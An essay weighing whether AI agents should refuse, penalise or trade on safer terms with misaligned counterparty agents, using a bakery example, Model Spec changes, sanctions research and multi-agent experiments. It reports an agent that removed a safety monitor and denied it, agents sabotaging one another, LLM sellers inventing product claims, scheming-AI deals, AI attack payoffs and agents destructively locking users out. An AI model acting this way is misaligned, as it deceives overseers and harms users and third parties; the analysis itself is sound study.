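The article's claims are narrower than its title suggests. It presents the case as strongest where agents exercise government power, and leaves open when the law should impose such requirements elsewhere. It treats central parts of criminal law as more important than niche rules, and sometimes allows an agent to take an action that may turn out to be illegal. Knowingly buying stolen goods is a crime in most legal systems, so an agent that followed even a short list of laws would refuse to do it. An obscure labelling rule is a weaker reason to refuse a deal.

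Because some legal risk is acceptable, an agent still has to judge probabilities. Any sack of flour might be stolen, and a buyer who has no reason to suspect theft does nothing wrong by buying it. A price far below the market rate is a reason to ask where the flour came from, and if the seller won't explain, the agent should decline.

Now suppose the flour is lawful and sound, but the seller cheated another bakery last month. Complicity depends on what this purchase contributes to, and buying the flour neither helps that fraud, which is over, nor conceals it. So neither complicity nor self-protection gives the agent a reason to refuse, unless the fraud makes the bakery's own deal too risky.

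The distinction is less comfortable when the wrong is still going on. A supplier may be cheap because it underpays its workers, and each order helps keep it in business. The law rarely treats an ordinary customer as an accomplice, but many customers would feel like one. A law-following agent could buy the flour, but it would do better to tell the owner about the underpayment first, since her conscience is at stake and she may prefer to pay more. The agent shouldn't decide for her by adopting a very broad idea of complicity. All trade with an offender makes the offender a little richer. If that were enough to make a buyer complicit, an agent would have to refuse to deal with every known rule-breaker, and a policy meant only for protection would end up punishing offenders.

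Agents may also invite each other to take part in wrongdoing, such as the price-fixing in Anthropic's experiment. An agent should decline such an invitation, because joining the agreement would itself be wrong, but it can keep buying from the others at prices it negotiates independently. It also should not get a third party to do what it may not do itself. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the latest version of OpenAI's rules has a new note against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. By that standard, an agent that may not buy stolen flour also may not have a broker buy it.

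### What OpenAI's rules imply

That version appeared on October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. These values cover people outside the conversation. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Those affected would include the owner of a wrongly blacklisted supplier. Third parties can also be a danger. Mowshowitz reports that the revised list covers risks from three sources: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers.

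The Model Spec's rule on side effects is the most relevant to refusals. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the new version with the one from August. OpenAI moved this rule from the "root" level, which no instruction in a conversation can override, to the "user" level, which a user can override explicitly. A side effect that harms other people more than social norms allow now requires the user's explicit and specific permission. Quietly buying from someone else is normal commercial behaviour and presumably needs no such permission. Putting a supplier on a list that a hundred other buyers follow could cost it $5,000 a month, and a general instruction to buy flour is hardly specific permission to do that.

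This is an inference from a general rule. The comparison by 日本時事新聞 lists no rule about when a model should refuse to deal with another agent, and the changes OpenAI announced don't cover the subject.

The October 2025 version came closer to addressing it. It told models to evaluate the trustworthiness of any counterparty before using a tool, which supports protective refusal. It also told them to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. If the bakery declines a deal, it can still buy next month, but it can't easily recall an accusation that other buyers have copied. The version also barred models from adopting goals of their own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. A model could consider such things only as a means of following its instructions. Under those rules, an agent could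 punish a forger if its user asked, but not on its own initiative.

It is uncertain whether that exact ban remains in the 2026 version, though Mowshowitz found the order of authority among instructions fundamentally unchanged. The revised document also warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for the user's, which suggests the ban may remain.

These are rules for how models should behave, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

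### Why leave penalties to institutions

Even an agent with its principal's permission may be the wrong party to impose a penalty. It usually has only a flag, a document and perhaps a few complaints to go on. A court or a well-run platform can notify the accused, demand evidence and hear an appeal. In the bakery's case, the supplier's owner may not know that her agent forged anything, so notifying her might be enough to stop it. An official can require the laboratory to open its records, whereas the bakery's agent can only ask. If the flag was wrong, a successful appeal clears the supplier with everyone who relies on the ruling, so the supplier doesn't have to persuade each of their agents separately.

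An institution can also decide how large the total penalty should be. If a hundred buyers each stop a $50 monthly trade for a year, the supplier loses $60,000 over a forgery that might have gained it $800. That may be a sensible deterrent if most forgeries go undetected, or it may be far too large. But none of the buyers chose the total, because each decided only whether to stop its own $50 trade.

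Similar concerns arise when an AI refuses its own user. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model should simply stop and explain that it can't continue, leaving the provider to decide whether to ban an account or call the authorities. The post objects to agents that go further, such as by locking people out of their own systems or leaving notes that stop other copies of the agent from finishing the task. An attacker could exploit such an agent by planting a file that makes an innocent user look guilty. A false alarm during routine maintenance could lead an agent to lock a hospital's medical records in the middle of critical procedures. Serious offenders could isolate their AI systems to avoid the lockouts, so the burden would fall on legitimate users.

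hadad wrote about users, and only part of the argument carries over to counterparties. An agent that sabotages its user betrays the person it works for, while the bakery's agent owes the flour supplier no loyalty. The worry about planted evidence does carry over, because a rival could plant a forged certificate as easily as an attacker could plant a file. So does the point about who bears the burden. A dishonest supplier can return under a new name, while an honest one with years of custom behind its name can't afford to abandon it. Applied to the bakery, the advice would be to decline the deal, tell the owner why, and leave any ban to the trading platform.

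OpenAI's October 2025 rules divided the work similarly. Automated monitoring, rather than the model, checked for violations of OpenAI's usage policies, and the company could refer the most serious threats to the police after human review.

### The reply from the enforcement side

Those who want agents to enforce rules can answer that these institutions are often too slow or too far away. A year's wait for a finding nearly halves the deterrent. The supplier may be in a country beyond the reach of the bakery's courts, and nobody will sue over a ten-cent payment. A court also needs to know who the defendant is. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law encourages agents to disclose whom they act for, so that the right party is liable in a dispute, and that computer scientists have largely neglected this in AI agents. A bakery that can't find out who owns the supplier's agent has nobody to sue,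 though it also has a good reason to protect itself by not buying from that agent.

The Knight paper raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that institutions themselves depend on private cooperation. If every agent leaves enforcement to the authorities, the authorities may have nobody to carry out their decisions.

Advocates of protective refusal can accept much of this. Once a regulator forbids trade with a supplier, a law-following agent has to stop buying from it. Agents can also help institutions gather evidence. The bakery's agent can save the forged certificate and tell the owner, who can send it to the food-safety authority. This works only if owners pass on what their agents find.

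Some rulings, however, don't restrict third parties. Suppose a court has ordered the supplier to repay another customer and the supplier ignores it. Buying its flour remains legal, and if the flour is tested before payment, the bakery runs no risk. An agent that refuses only to protect its user will therefore buy, and the supplier loses no business from it by defying the court. A trading platform could fix this by suspending sellers with unpaid judgments, which would apply the same rule to every buyer and leave the bakery's agent with no decision to make. But platforms earn fees from the sellers they would have to suspend, and agents that pay each other directly may not use a platform at all. Without such suspensions, the supplier will face no pressure from buyers unless some of them have told their agents to give up good deals to support the court's ruling.

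## The case for continuing to trade on safer terms

Instead of buying from the flagged supplier on ordinary terms or going elsewhere, the bakery's agent could change the terms so that the supplier gains little by cheating and the bakery loses little if it is cheated. People who favour this approach think that refusal wastes deals that would have benefited both sides and may make the refused agents behave worse.

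### Partly conflicting aims

A misaligned agent's goals can differ from its counterparty's without being opposed to them. Suppose the supplier's agent forges certificates because it puts closing sales ahead of everything else. The bakery wants sound flour, so a deal in which an inspector checks the flour first can satisfy both. A deal is impossible only if the agent values the other side's loss for its own sake. *Being honest with AIs*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies the same reasoning to developers and their own systems, which could have different goals without being in conflict.

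Treating every misaligned agent as an enemy can also create hostility. The three coding agents in Anthropic's experiment had conflicting instructions, but they turned to sabotage because each believed the others were saboteurs. Similarly, a supplier that expects a permanent ban for admitting to a forgery has good reason to hide it.

This shows only that good deals are possible. Nobody knows how many misaligned agents are like this one, and the bakery would still need a reason to expect the supplier to keep its side of the deal.

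### Why an AI with nothing to lose is dangerous

The most detailed argument that trade can supply such a reason comes from a law professor and a philosopher. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future AIs that are roughly as capable as people and have goals their developers didn't intend. The law treats such an AI as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, with the backing of courts and police. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. In their model, each side either attacks, trying to disable the other for good, or ignores it. The AIs' payoff comes first:

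| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking gets the AIs 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans ignore them, and 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect to be treated as badly as possible.

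Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small sales. The buyer's payoff comes first here:

| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Seller delivers, buyer doesn't pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
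| Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does, so they don't trade. If a court makes whoever cheats pay, each side does better by keeping the agreement. One sale earns each side 3, compared with 5,000 for a surprise attack, but sales can continue, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than an attack would have earned.

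This total is not discounted. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just increase the number of sales needed, but that is true only if the players are very patient. If a payoff at the next sale is worth *δ* times as much as one today, an endless series of sales is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. At 0.95, the flour supplier's figure, the series is worth 60. The result also depends on how much one betrayal brings in compared with one honest deal. The payoffs here are only illustrative, and the paper's appendix uses a version in which three rounds of cooperation are enough.

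Even with patient players, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. The evidence that trade has this effect comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less interfaith conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace.

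### What carries over to trade between agents

Much of this doesn't apply to the bakery and its supplier. If the bakery refuses to buy, the supplier's agent loses a sale but continues to exist. The agent also doesn't need legal rights of its own, because its owner can already sign contracts, hold property and go to court.

The importance of having something to lose does carry over. As in Greif's account of the Maghribi traders, a supplier that most buyers refuse has less reason to stay honest. If every lawful buyer has refused it for good, selling bad flour to anyone who will still take it may be its best option. Similarly, someone who already faces execution has little more to fear from committing another crime.

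This is an argument only against total and permanent exclusion. Salib and Goldstein would themselves bar an AI that broke the law from some transactions, much as a dishonest lawyer can be disbarred. Such a ban deters because the AI still has other business to lose.

Who bears the loss also matters. A dishonest owner will weigh it against the gain from cheating. If the agent forged certificates against its owner's wishes, the loss may not influence the agent, but it gives the owner a reason to replace the agent. If an outsider has hijacked the agent, the supplier bears the loss and the outsider loses nothing.

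### Proposals for deals with scheming AIs

Safety researchers have also proposed bargains between developers and AIs that secretly work against them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers an AI that is too weak to take control and that expects to be replaced by a more capable model. The developer would pay it to reveal its own misalignment, report security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. The money would go to a foundation acting for the AI, and most of it would stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

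The main obstacle is that the AI may not believe the offer. Its developer controls much of what it reads, and it can't sue for payment. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests that the developer sign a contract with a third party. The AI would then have to trust the third party, and trust courts to enforce an ordinary contract between humans, but it wouldn't need to trust the developer.

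Buyers shouldn't copy the payments for good behaviour, because paying forgers to stop would encourage forgery. They can still use escrow, and in ordinary trade the agent's owner can already hold the enforceable contract. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also recommends considering deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. For the bakery, that means paying for flour it can test now rather than for a promise of honest deliveries all year. The taxonomy argues that some deals can work even if the AI lacks consistent goals, as long as the offer improves the AI's behaviour and the AI responds to whether the other side follows through. The bakery can therefore set terms without knowing what the supplier's agent ultimately wants.

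### Terms for the flagged supplier

A supplier that this detector has flagged has about a 27% chance of being a cheat, as explained in a later section. On ordinary terms, the bakery would lose about $122 on average by buying from it. Suppose the supplier posts a $900 bond, which a third party pays to the bakery if the flour turns out to be bad. Cheating then costs the bakery $100 instead of $1,000, and the deal is worth about $119 on average, which is better than no deal but worse than the $150 alternative.

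This assumes that the bond doesn't change the supplier's behaviour, but it probably would. Cheating brings in an extra $800. Even if the supplier loses the bond only nine times in ten, that costs it $810 on average, before counting any lost customers. The table shows how much this and other changes matter:

| Terms | Average value to the bakery |
|---|---|
| Ordinary terms | −$122 |
| $900 bond that deters no cheats | $119 |
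| $900 bond that deters half of the cheats | $160 |
| Test before payment, too late to buy elsewhere if the flour fails | $146, less the cost of the test |
| Test before payment, with time to buy elsewhere | $187, less the cost of the test |
| Next-best supplier | $150 |

The figures for bonds depend on the bonds always paying out, and those for tests depend on the laboratory making no mistakes. If the bakery has time to switch suppliers, it can pay up to about $37 for a test and still do better than if it went straight to the alternative supplier. If it needs the flour tomorrow, it should buy elsewhere, unless the bond would deter enough cheats.

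A bond has a big advantage over a boycott because it doesn't need other buyers to take part. In the earlier calculation, 94% of buyers had to refuse before cheating became unprofitable, and if the detection rate fell to 80%, even universal refusal wasn't enough. At that rate, a bond slightly above $1,000 would be enough by itself. The supplier also can't avoid the penalty by returning under a new name, because it has already handed over the money. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which studies reputation among agents without persistent identities, adds a similar deposit to its model to increase what an agent can lose through misconduct.

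Honest suppliers have to post bonds too. If the supplier values a dollar next month at 95 cents today, locking up $900 for a month costs it $45, nearly all of its $50 profit. One bond could cover many customers, but a $900 bond wouldn't stop a supplier from cheating a hundred bakeries in the same month. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing resources instead of cash, which might suit software firms better than it would suit mills.

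Escrow and payment on delivery protect the price of the goods. They work best when a machine can check the delivery. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes one agent hiring another for a computing task, with a blockchain program that holds the payment until it verifies a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. Flour can't be verified this way, so somebody has to inspect it. Mao and colleagues list several ways to corrupt an agent that does this job. A seller could bribe it, secretly run it, or flood the pool of evaluators with its own agents. The buyer can cheat too, since the bakery would collect $900 if it got good flour declared bad. So neither side should choose the inspector alone.

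Small first orders limit the bakery's loss while it learns about the supplier. If half of the cheats behave honestly on a trial order, a good delivery reduces the chance that the supplier is a cheat from 27% to about 16%. That is still far above 4%, the threshold at which the bakery should prefer the alternative to buying from this supplier on ordinary terms. More small orders won't expose a patient cheat, who will deliver good flour until a large order arrives.

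Human approval helps most with unusual or expensive deals, because a person's time would cost more than a ten-cent purchase. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that firms require approval before an agent commits to anything irreversible or high-value. It also recommends cancellation periods, so that people can contest or undo a bad agreement, but warns that these work only when deals happen slowly enough for people to keep up.

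Few agents trade on such terms yet. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) reports that users of AI agents typically pay in advance and bear the remaining risk. It proposes a shared standard for escrow, collateral, claims and reimbursement, but acknowledges that these arrangements limit losses without preventing failures.

### Agents that won't keep their word

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that humans shouldn't make deals with an AI that might become a superintelligence. Such an AI probably wouldn't value promises for their own sake, and it would have no practical reason to keep them once nobody could punish it. Even a sincere promise from a weaker AI might not bind the more capable one it became.

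The page compares this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. You should buy only if the car is more than 80% likely to work, and you can't judge that from his assurances. He may be honest with mechanics, who can check the car, while selling broken cars to everyone else.

A flour supplier can be punished, and *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals. Safer terms also depend less on promises. With a bond, a third party already holds the money, and a laboratory can test the flour. But these terms protect the bakery only if the supplier's agent can't fool the laboratory or break into the escrow account. A much more capable agent might do both, so safer terms become less reliable as the gap in capability between the two agents grows.

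Agents that ignore the law also make contracts harder to trust. Suppose the supplier uses one of the "AI henchmen" that O'Keefe and colleagues warn about. The bakery might win a lawsuit but be unable to collect because the agent had moved the supplier's money out of reach. Even an honest supplier may struggle to convince the bakery that its agent won't do this. A bond solves much of the problem, because the agent doesn't control the deposit. It is less useful for long agreements about conduct, where nobody can say in advance how much a breach would cost.

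### Money, access and harm to outsiders

Trade also gives the counterparty money. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could spend it on weapons, political influence or improving itself, until it was strong enough to have no reason to cooperate. They would make its rights conditional on duties, such as disclosing how it uses computing power and not improving itself without human oversight. Because a violation might not have caused any harm yet, they would base penalties on how much it helped the AI become ungovernable. Enforcing these duties requires an authority that can detect violations, which a business such as a bakery can't provide.

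A misaligned agent that sells flour is unlikely to become dangerous on $50 a month. An agent that wants to be paid in computing power, or needs administrator access to the buyer's systems, is more worrying, and escrow wouldn't reduce that risk because the agent would still get what it asked for. Even negotiating carries some risk, because the supplier's messages could contain a prompt injection that does harm before the buyer has any flour to inspect.

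Terms that protect the buyer may not protect anyone else. Suppose again that bad flour would make the bakery's customers ill and cost them $4,000. If the $900 bond deters nobody, the deal is still worth $119 to the bakery, but about −$955 once the agent counts the customers' losses. A larger bond could compensate the customers, but they would still have been ill. Testing the flour before anyone bakes with it would prevent the illness, so an agent should prefer tests to bonds when outsiders are at risk.

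### Which misconduct safer terms can handle

Safer terms work best when the misconduct harms the buyer, comes to light before the seller gets the money, and does damage that money can repair. Other cases are harder:

| Misconduct | What safer terms can do |
|---|---|
| Missing or substandard goods | Escrow and inspection deal with most cases |
| A forged certificate | Inspection works if someone can test the goods themselves |
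| A defect that appears months later | A bond helps only if the third party holds it for that long |
| Stolen data or planted code | Limited access helps, but a refund won't recover the data |
| Harm to the buyer's customers | Testing before use can prevent it, while a bond can only compensate |
| Stolen goods or price-fixing | Nothing, because the deal itself is wrong |
| Past wrongs against other people | Nothing, unless the buyer makes putting them right a condition of the deal |

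The supplier that ignores a court order to repay another customer belongs in the last row. The bakery could make repayment a condition of its next order, which would give the supplier a reason to obey the court. But this works only if the bakery is prepared to punish the supplier by refusing to order when it still won't pay.

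## Whether being refused changes behaviour

The bakery's refusal would get the other customer repaid only if the bakery's orders were worth more to the supplier than its debt. More generally, refusal can deter an agent from cheating or reform one that has already cheated. The deterrence condition given earlier shows when a supplier that knows the odds and acts on them should stay honest, but not whether real suppliers behave like that. Most of the evidence is about states and people, who may respond differently from AI agents. Experiments with AI agents are few and recent.

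### Sanctions between states

The best-known count of economic sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). Its second edition covered 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 in which governments restricted trade, aid or finance to change another country's behaviour. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. Forty cases, about a third, met this standard.

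Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined those 40 cases and accepted only 5 as successes, which would put the success rate at about 4%. To count as a success, the target had to concede a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, with no better explanation for the concession. Pape found that force had decided the outcome in 18 cases. For example, India's sanctions against the state of Hyderabad had been counted as a success, but Indian troops had conquered Hyderabad in four days. In 8 other cases, the target made no real concession. Pape classed another 6 as trade disputes rather than sanctions, and thought 3 were impossible to decide. Elliott debated the recount with him the following year, but Pape kept to his view in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998).

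Pape's count is probably the better guide to whether sanctions alone can make a government give up an important policy. It is less useful as a guide to commerce, because he deliberately excluded trade disputes and accepts that economic pressure can work in them. A government in a trade dispute gives in when it would lose more by resisting than by conceding, and a flour supplier would probably reason the same way. Pape attributes states' resistance mainly to nationalism, which has no obvious equivalent for a flour supplier. But he also points out that states replace lost trade, and a supplier can do that too.

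Both counts may miss the most successful cases. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede as soon as it is threatened with them. Most successes should therefore come at the threat stage, and imposed sanctions should mostly hit targets that have decided to hold out. To study this, researchers built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which includes threats that were never carried out. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* reports that Bapat and colleagues used this dataset to show that threats are far more effective when they promise severe costs.

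If AI agents respond as Drezner expects governments to, an effective blacklist will have few names on it and will seem to do very little. But a blacklist will also be short if nobody checks certificates, so its length is weak evidence of whether it works.

It is less clear what separates successful sanctions from failures. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* drew on 174 case studies and again found that about a third succeeded. Modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 30% for all other goals. But this gap is not very robust, since in the second edition modest demands succeeded 33% of the time and other goals about 35%. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the earlier data with a different statistical method and found that most of the relationships behind the book's advice were not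 statistically significant.

The number of countries taking part in sanctions seems to matter mainly when the demand is large. Hufbauer and colleagues found that, for goals such as the surrender of territory, successful sanctions had far more international cooperation than failed ones. Countries with modest demands seldom sought help. Excluding Iraq, an extreme case, successful sanctions cost their targets 3.3% of national income on average, about twice as much as failed ones. Sanctions also worked more often against friends (46%) than against adversaries (19%), which usually have less trade and goodwill to lose.

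A target that can deal with others has less reason to give in. For instance, when one country stopped buying oil from an exporter, the boycott had little effect because the exporter could sell the oil to somebody else. Flour is nearly as easy to sell elsewhere, so one bakery's refusal to buy it would probably achieve little.

### Excluding people from a group

Experiments with people give cleaner evidence, because researchers can compare groups that can exclude members with groups that can't. Many of these experiments use the public-goods game. In a typical version, four players get 20 tokens each per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so it is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody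 contributes. But a player who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends with 44, and the others end with 24. Taking the benefit without contributing is called free-riding. People typically start by contributing about half of their tokens and then contribute less each round.

In *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2005), Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let players see each other's contributions and vote, at a small cost, to expel people from the group. Expelled players had to play in a separate group where they had less to gain. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what players had, well above the level in groups that couldn't expel anyone. This is strong evidence that the threat deterred free-riding. The experiment couldn't test whether exclusion reforms people, because expelled players couldn't return.

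Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Michael Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, let excluded people return. Their 216 participants played in groups of four and changed groups after every round. In one version, players could send a note about a former partner to that person's next group. In another, the next group could also vote to make someone sit out the round. Players contributed most when they could both gossip and exclude. After being excluded, people contributed about as much as those who had not been excluded.

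This is the best evidence that refusal can reform offenders, but the experiment's conditions favoured reform. Exclusion was brief, and the people who returned could earn more by cooperating. They also knew that their next partners might hear about them. A supplier on a permanent blacklist has no such reason to improve. In both experiments, players had little chance of escaping their record or finding a better game elsewhere, and the people judging them had accurate information about their contributions.

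### Bad ratings and consumer boycotts

Sellers in real markets have more ways to avoid being refused. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick et al., 2006) reports a field experiment in which an established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched lots under the usual name and under new names with little history. Buyers paid about 8% more when they saw the established name. In a second test, giving some of the new names one or two negative ratings made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay.

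A seller on that market would have to accept prices about 8% lower after whitewashing. Suppose the flour supplier, which charges the bakery's market $500 a month, cheats, changes its name and has to accept 8% less for a year. It would lose $40 of its $50 monthly profit, or about $349 over the year at the earlier discount rate. The forgery brought in $800, so this penalty wouldn't deter it.

Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Buyers apparently responded when a seller with a clean record got a bad rating, even though they had ignored bad ratings on newcomers.

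The sellers do not appear to have reformed. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and hurt sales much less. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the market, and just before leaving they collected more negative ratings than usual. They may have taken less care because they had less to lose, or they may have already decided to leave and were cheating while they could. Either way, losing customers made many sellers leave rather than improve. That still protects buyers unless the sellers return under new names.

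A boycott can change behaviour if the offender wants to stay in business and can easily do what the boycotters ask. In the summer of 2011, Israeli consumers used Facebook to organise a boycott of cottage cheese after years of rising prices. In *Consumers' Activism*, Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel (2017) estimated that demand at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott. Manufacturers cut their prices immediately, and prices were still low years later.

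That is much less than the 94% participation needed to deter the flour supplier. But the manufacturers were large, well-known firms that couldn't change their names, and they could comply by changing a price. Hendel and his co-authors also found that prices stayed below the level that lost demand alone would explain. They suggest that the firms also feared price controls and lawsuits. If so, the refusal worked partly because the state might act on the same complaint.

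### When AI agents can punish each other

AI agents have also played the public-goods game, with less encouraging results for anyone who hopes they will enforce rules. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same language model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens. They could spend one of these to give another member a token or to take three away. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment of the same kind:

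| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. As a group, these models contributed less than the others. The worst was o1-mini, which contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. In one round, it wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff in a group without sanctions. In most rounds it chose the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish it. Similarly, if dishonest agents can choose between a market with a blacklist and one without, many will presumably choose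 the one without.

All the models gave more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. GPT-4o never free-rode by the researchers' definition and hardly ever punished anyone, so punishment can't explain its cooperation. An agent like GPT-4o might keep its own promises but do little to enforce anyone else's. The models date from early 2025, and later ones may differ. The researchers could afford only one run for two of the reasoning models.

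Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested punishment more directly by comparing games with and without it. Four agents played ten rounds, and in some games they could pay one token to take three from another player anonymously. In experiments with people, this option raised contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens. With AI agents, final contributions fell slightly at every model size:

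| Model size (billions of parameters) | No punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

One likely reason is that the agents often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment. Some people do this too, usually as revenge on whoever punished them. The agents showed no sign of revenge, and at two of these sizes the largest contributors were already the main targets in the first round. Only the largest model clearly targeted free-riders. Changing whether the instructions called the penalty a punishment, a deduction or a fee made no consistent difference.

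These results are weak evidence about the most capable agents. All six models belong to one older family, Qwen 2.5, and the largest is small by current standards. Teo also warns that the direction of punishment changed with model size and wording, and that the software recorded any answer it couldn't parse as no punishment. Still, the study suggests that agents that merely have the power to punish may use it badly, whereas the earlier boycott experiment by Sun and colleagues fixed most agents as compliant and trained them to go after offenders.

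### When AI agents can lose partners

In both of these experiments, agents kept playing the same game with those they had punished. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing refusal. After each encounter, agents wrote a short description of the other agent's reputation and scored it between −1 and 1. They could pass on gossip, and then decided whether to stay connected to that agent for future deals. The games were a prisoner's dilemma (a two-player game in which each does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does), a resource-sharing task and an investment game.

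The reputation system sustained cooperation in all three settings, whereas without it agents exploited each other and cooperation collapsed. Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and cut off those who exploited others. Removing any one part of the system reduced cooperation. Unlike people, the agents preferred to share good news about others rather than bad news, which could be a weakness in a market that relies on complaints.

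It is hard to tell how much of this was deterrence. The system also had agents track their own reputations, which may have reminded them to behave well. Cooperation can also survive because honest agents deal mainly with each other, even if the exploiters never change. That would be good for the bakery, but it supports protective refusal more than punitive refusal.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in a simulated marketplace, where language models wrote product listings using real catalogues from 3,350 brands. Under competitive pressure, the models invented attributes such as "organic" or "fully waterproof". Even when they were instructed to be honest, between 63% and 80% of their listings contained invented attributes, depending on the model.

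The platform couldn't check these claims, so it relied on complaints, some of them mistaken. Too many complaints lowered a seller's star rating, and a lower rating meant fewer sales. The drop in reputation each round was:

penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × (complaint rate − *τ*), or zero if the complaint rate is below *τ*

Here *c* sets the overall severity and *r* is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1. The allowance *τ* offsets about as many complaints as an honest seller would receive by mistake. The parameter *λ* makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less. A flat penalty without the allowance reduced honest sellers' sales by 9%, whereas this one did not reduce them.

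Yang and colleagues compared three groups of sellers to find out what changed their behaviour. The first group received a general note asking them to reflect on their work, but faced no penalty. The second received the same note and faced the penalty. The third faced the penalty and, whenever their rating fell, received a note telling them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have hurt them. This note didn't mention honesty.

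The penalty alone made almost no difference. Sellers lost customers but kept inventing attributes. With the specific note and a memory that retained it for the rest of the run, the share of invented claims fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Without the memory, sellers became honest while their ratings were falling but started lying again when the ratings recovered.

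This is a serious problem for the simple version of the deterrence argument, in which a supplier weighs the gain from cheating against the business it will lose. These sellers lost business but apparently didn't connect the loss with their lies until something prompted them to. A human owner might make the connection and change the agent's instructions, though the simulation had no such owner. The penalty still protected buyers from sellers that kept lying, because fewer bought from them.

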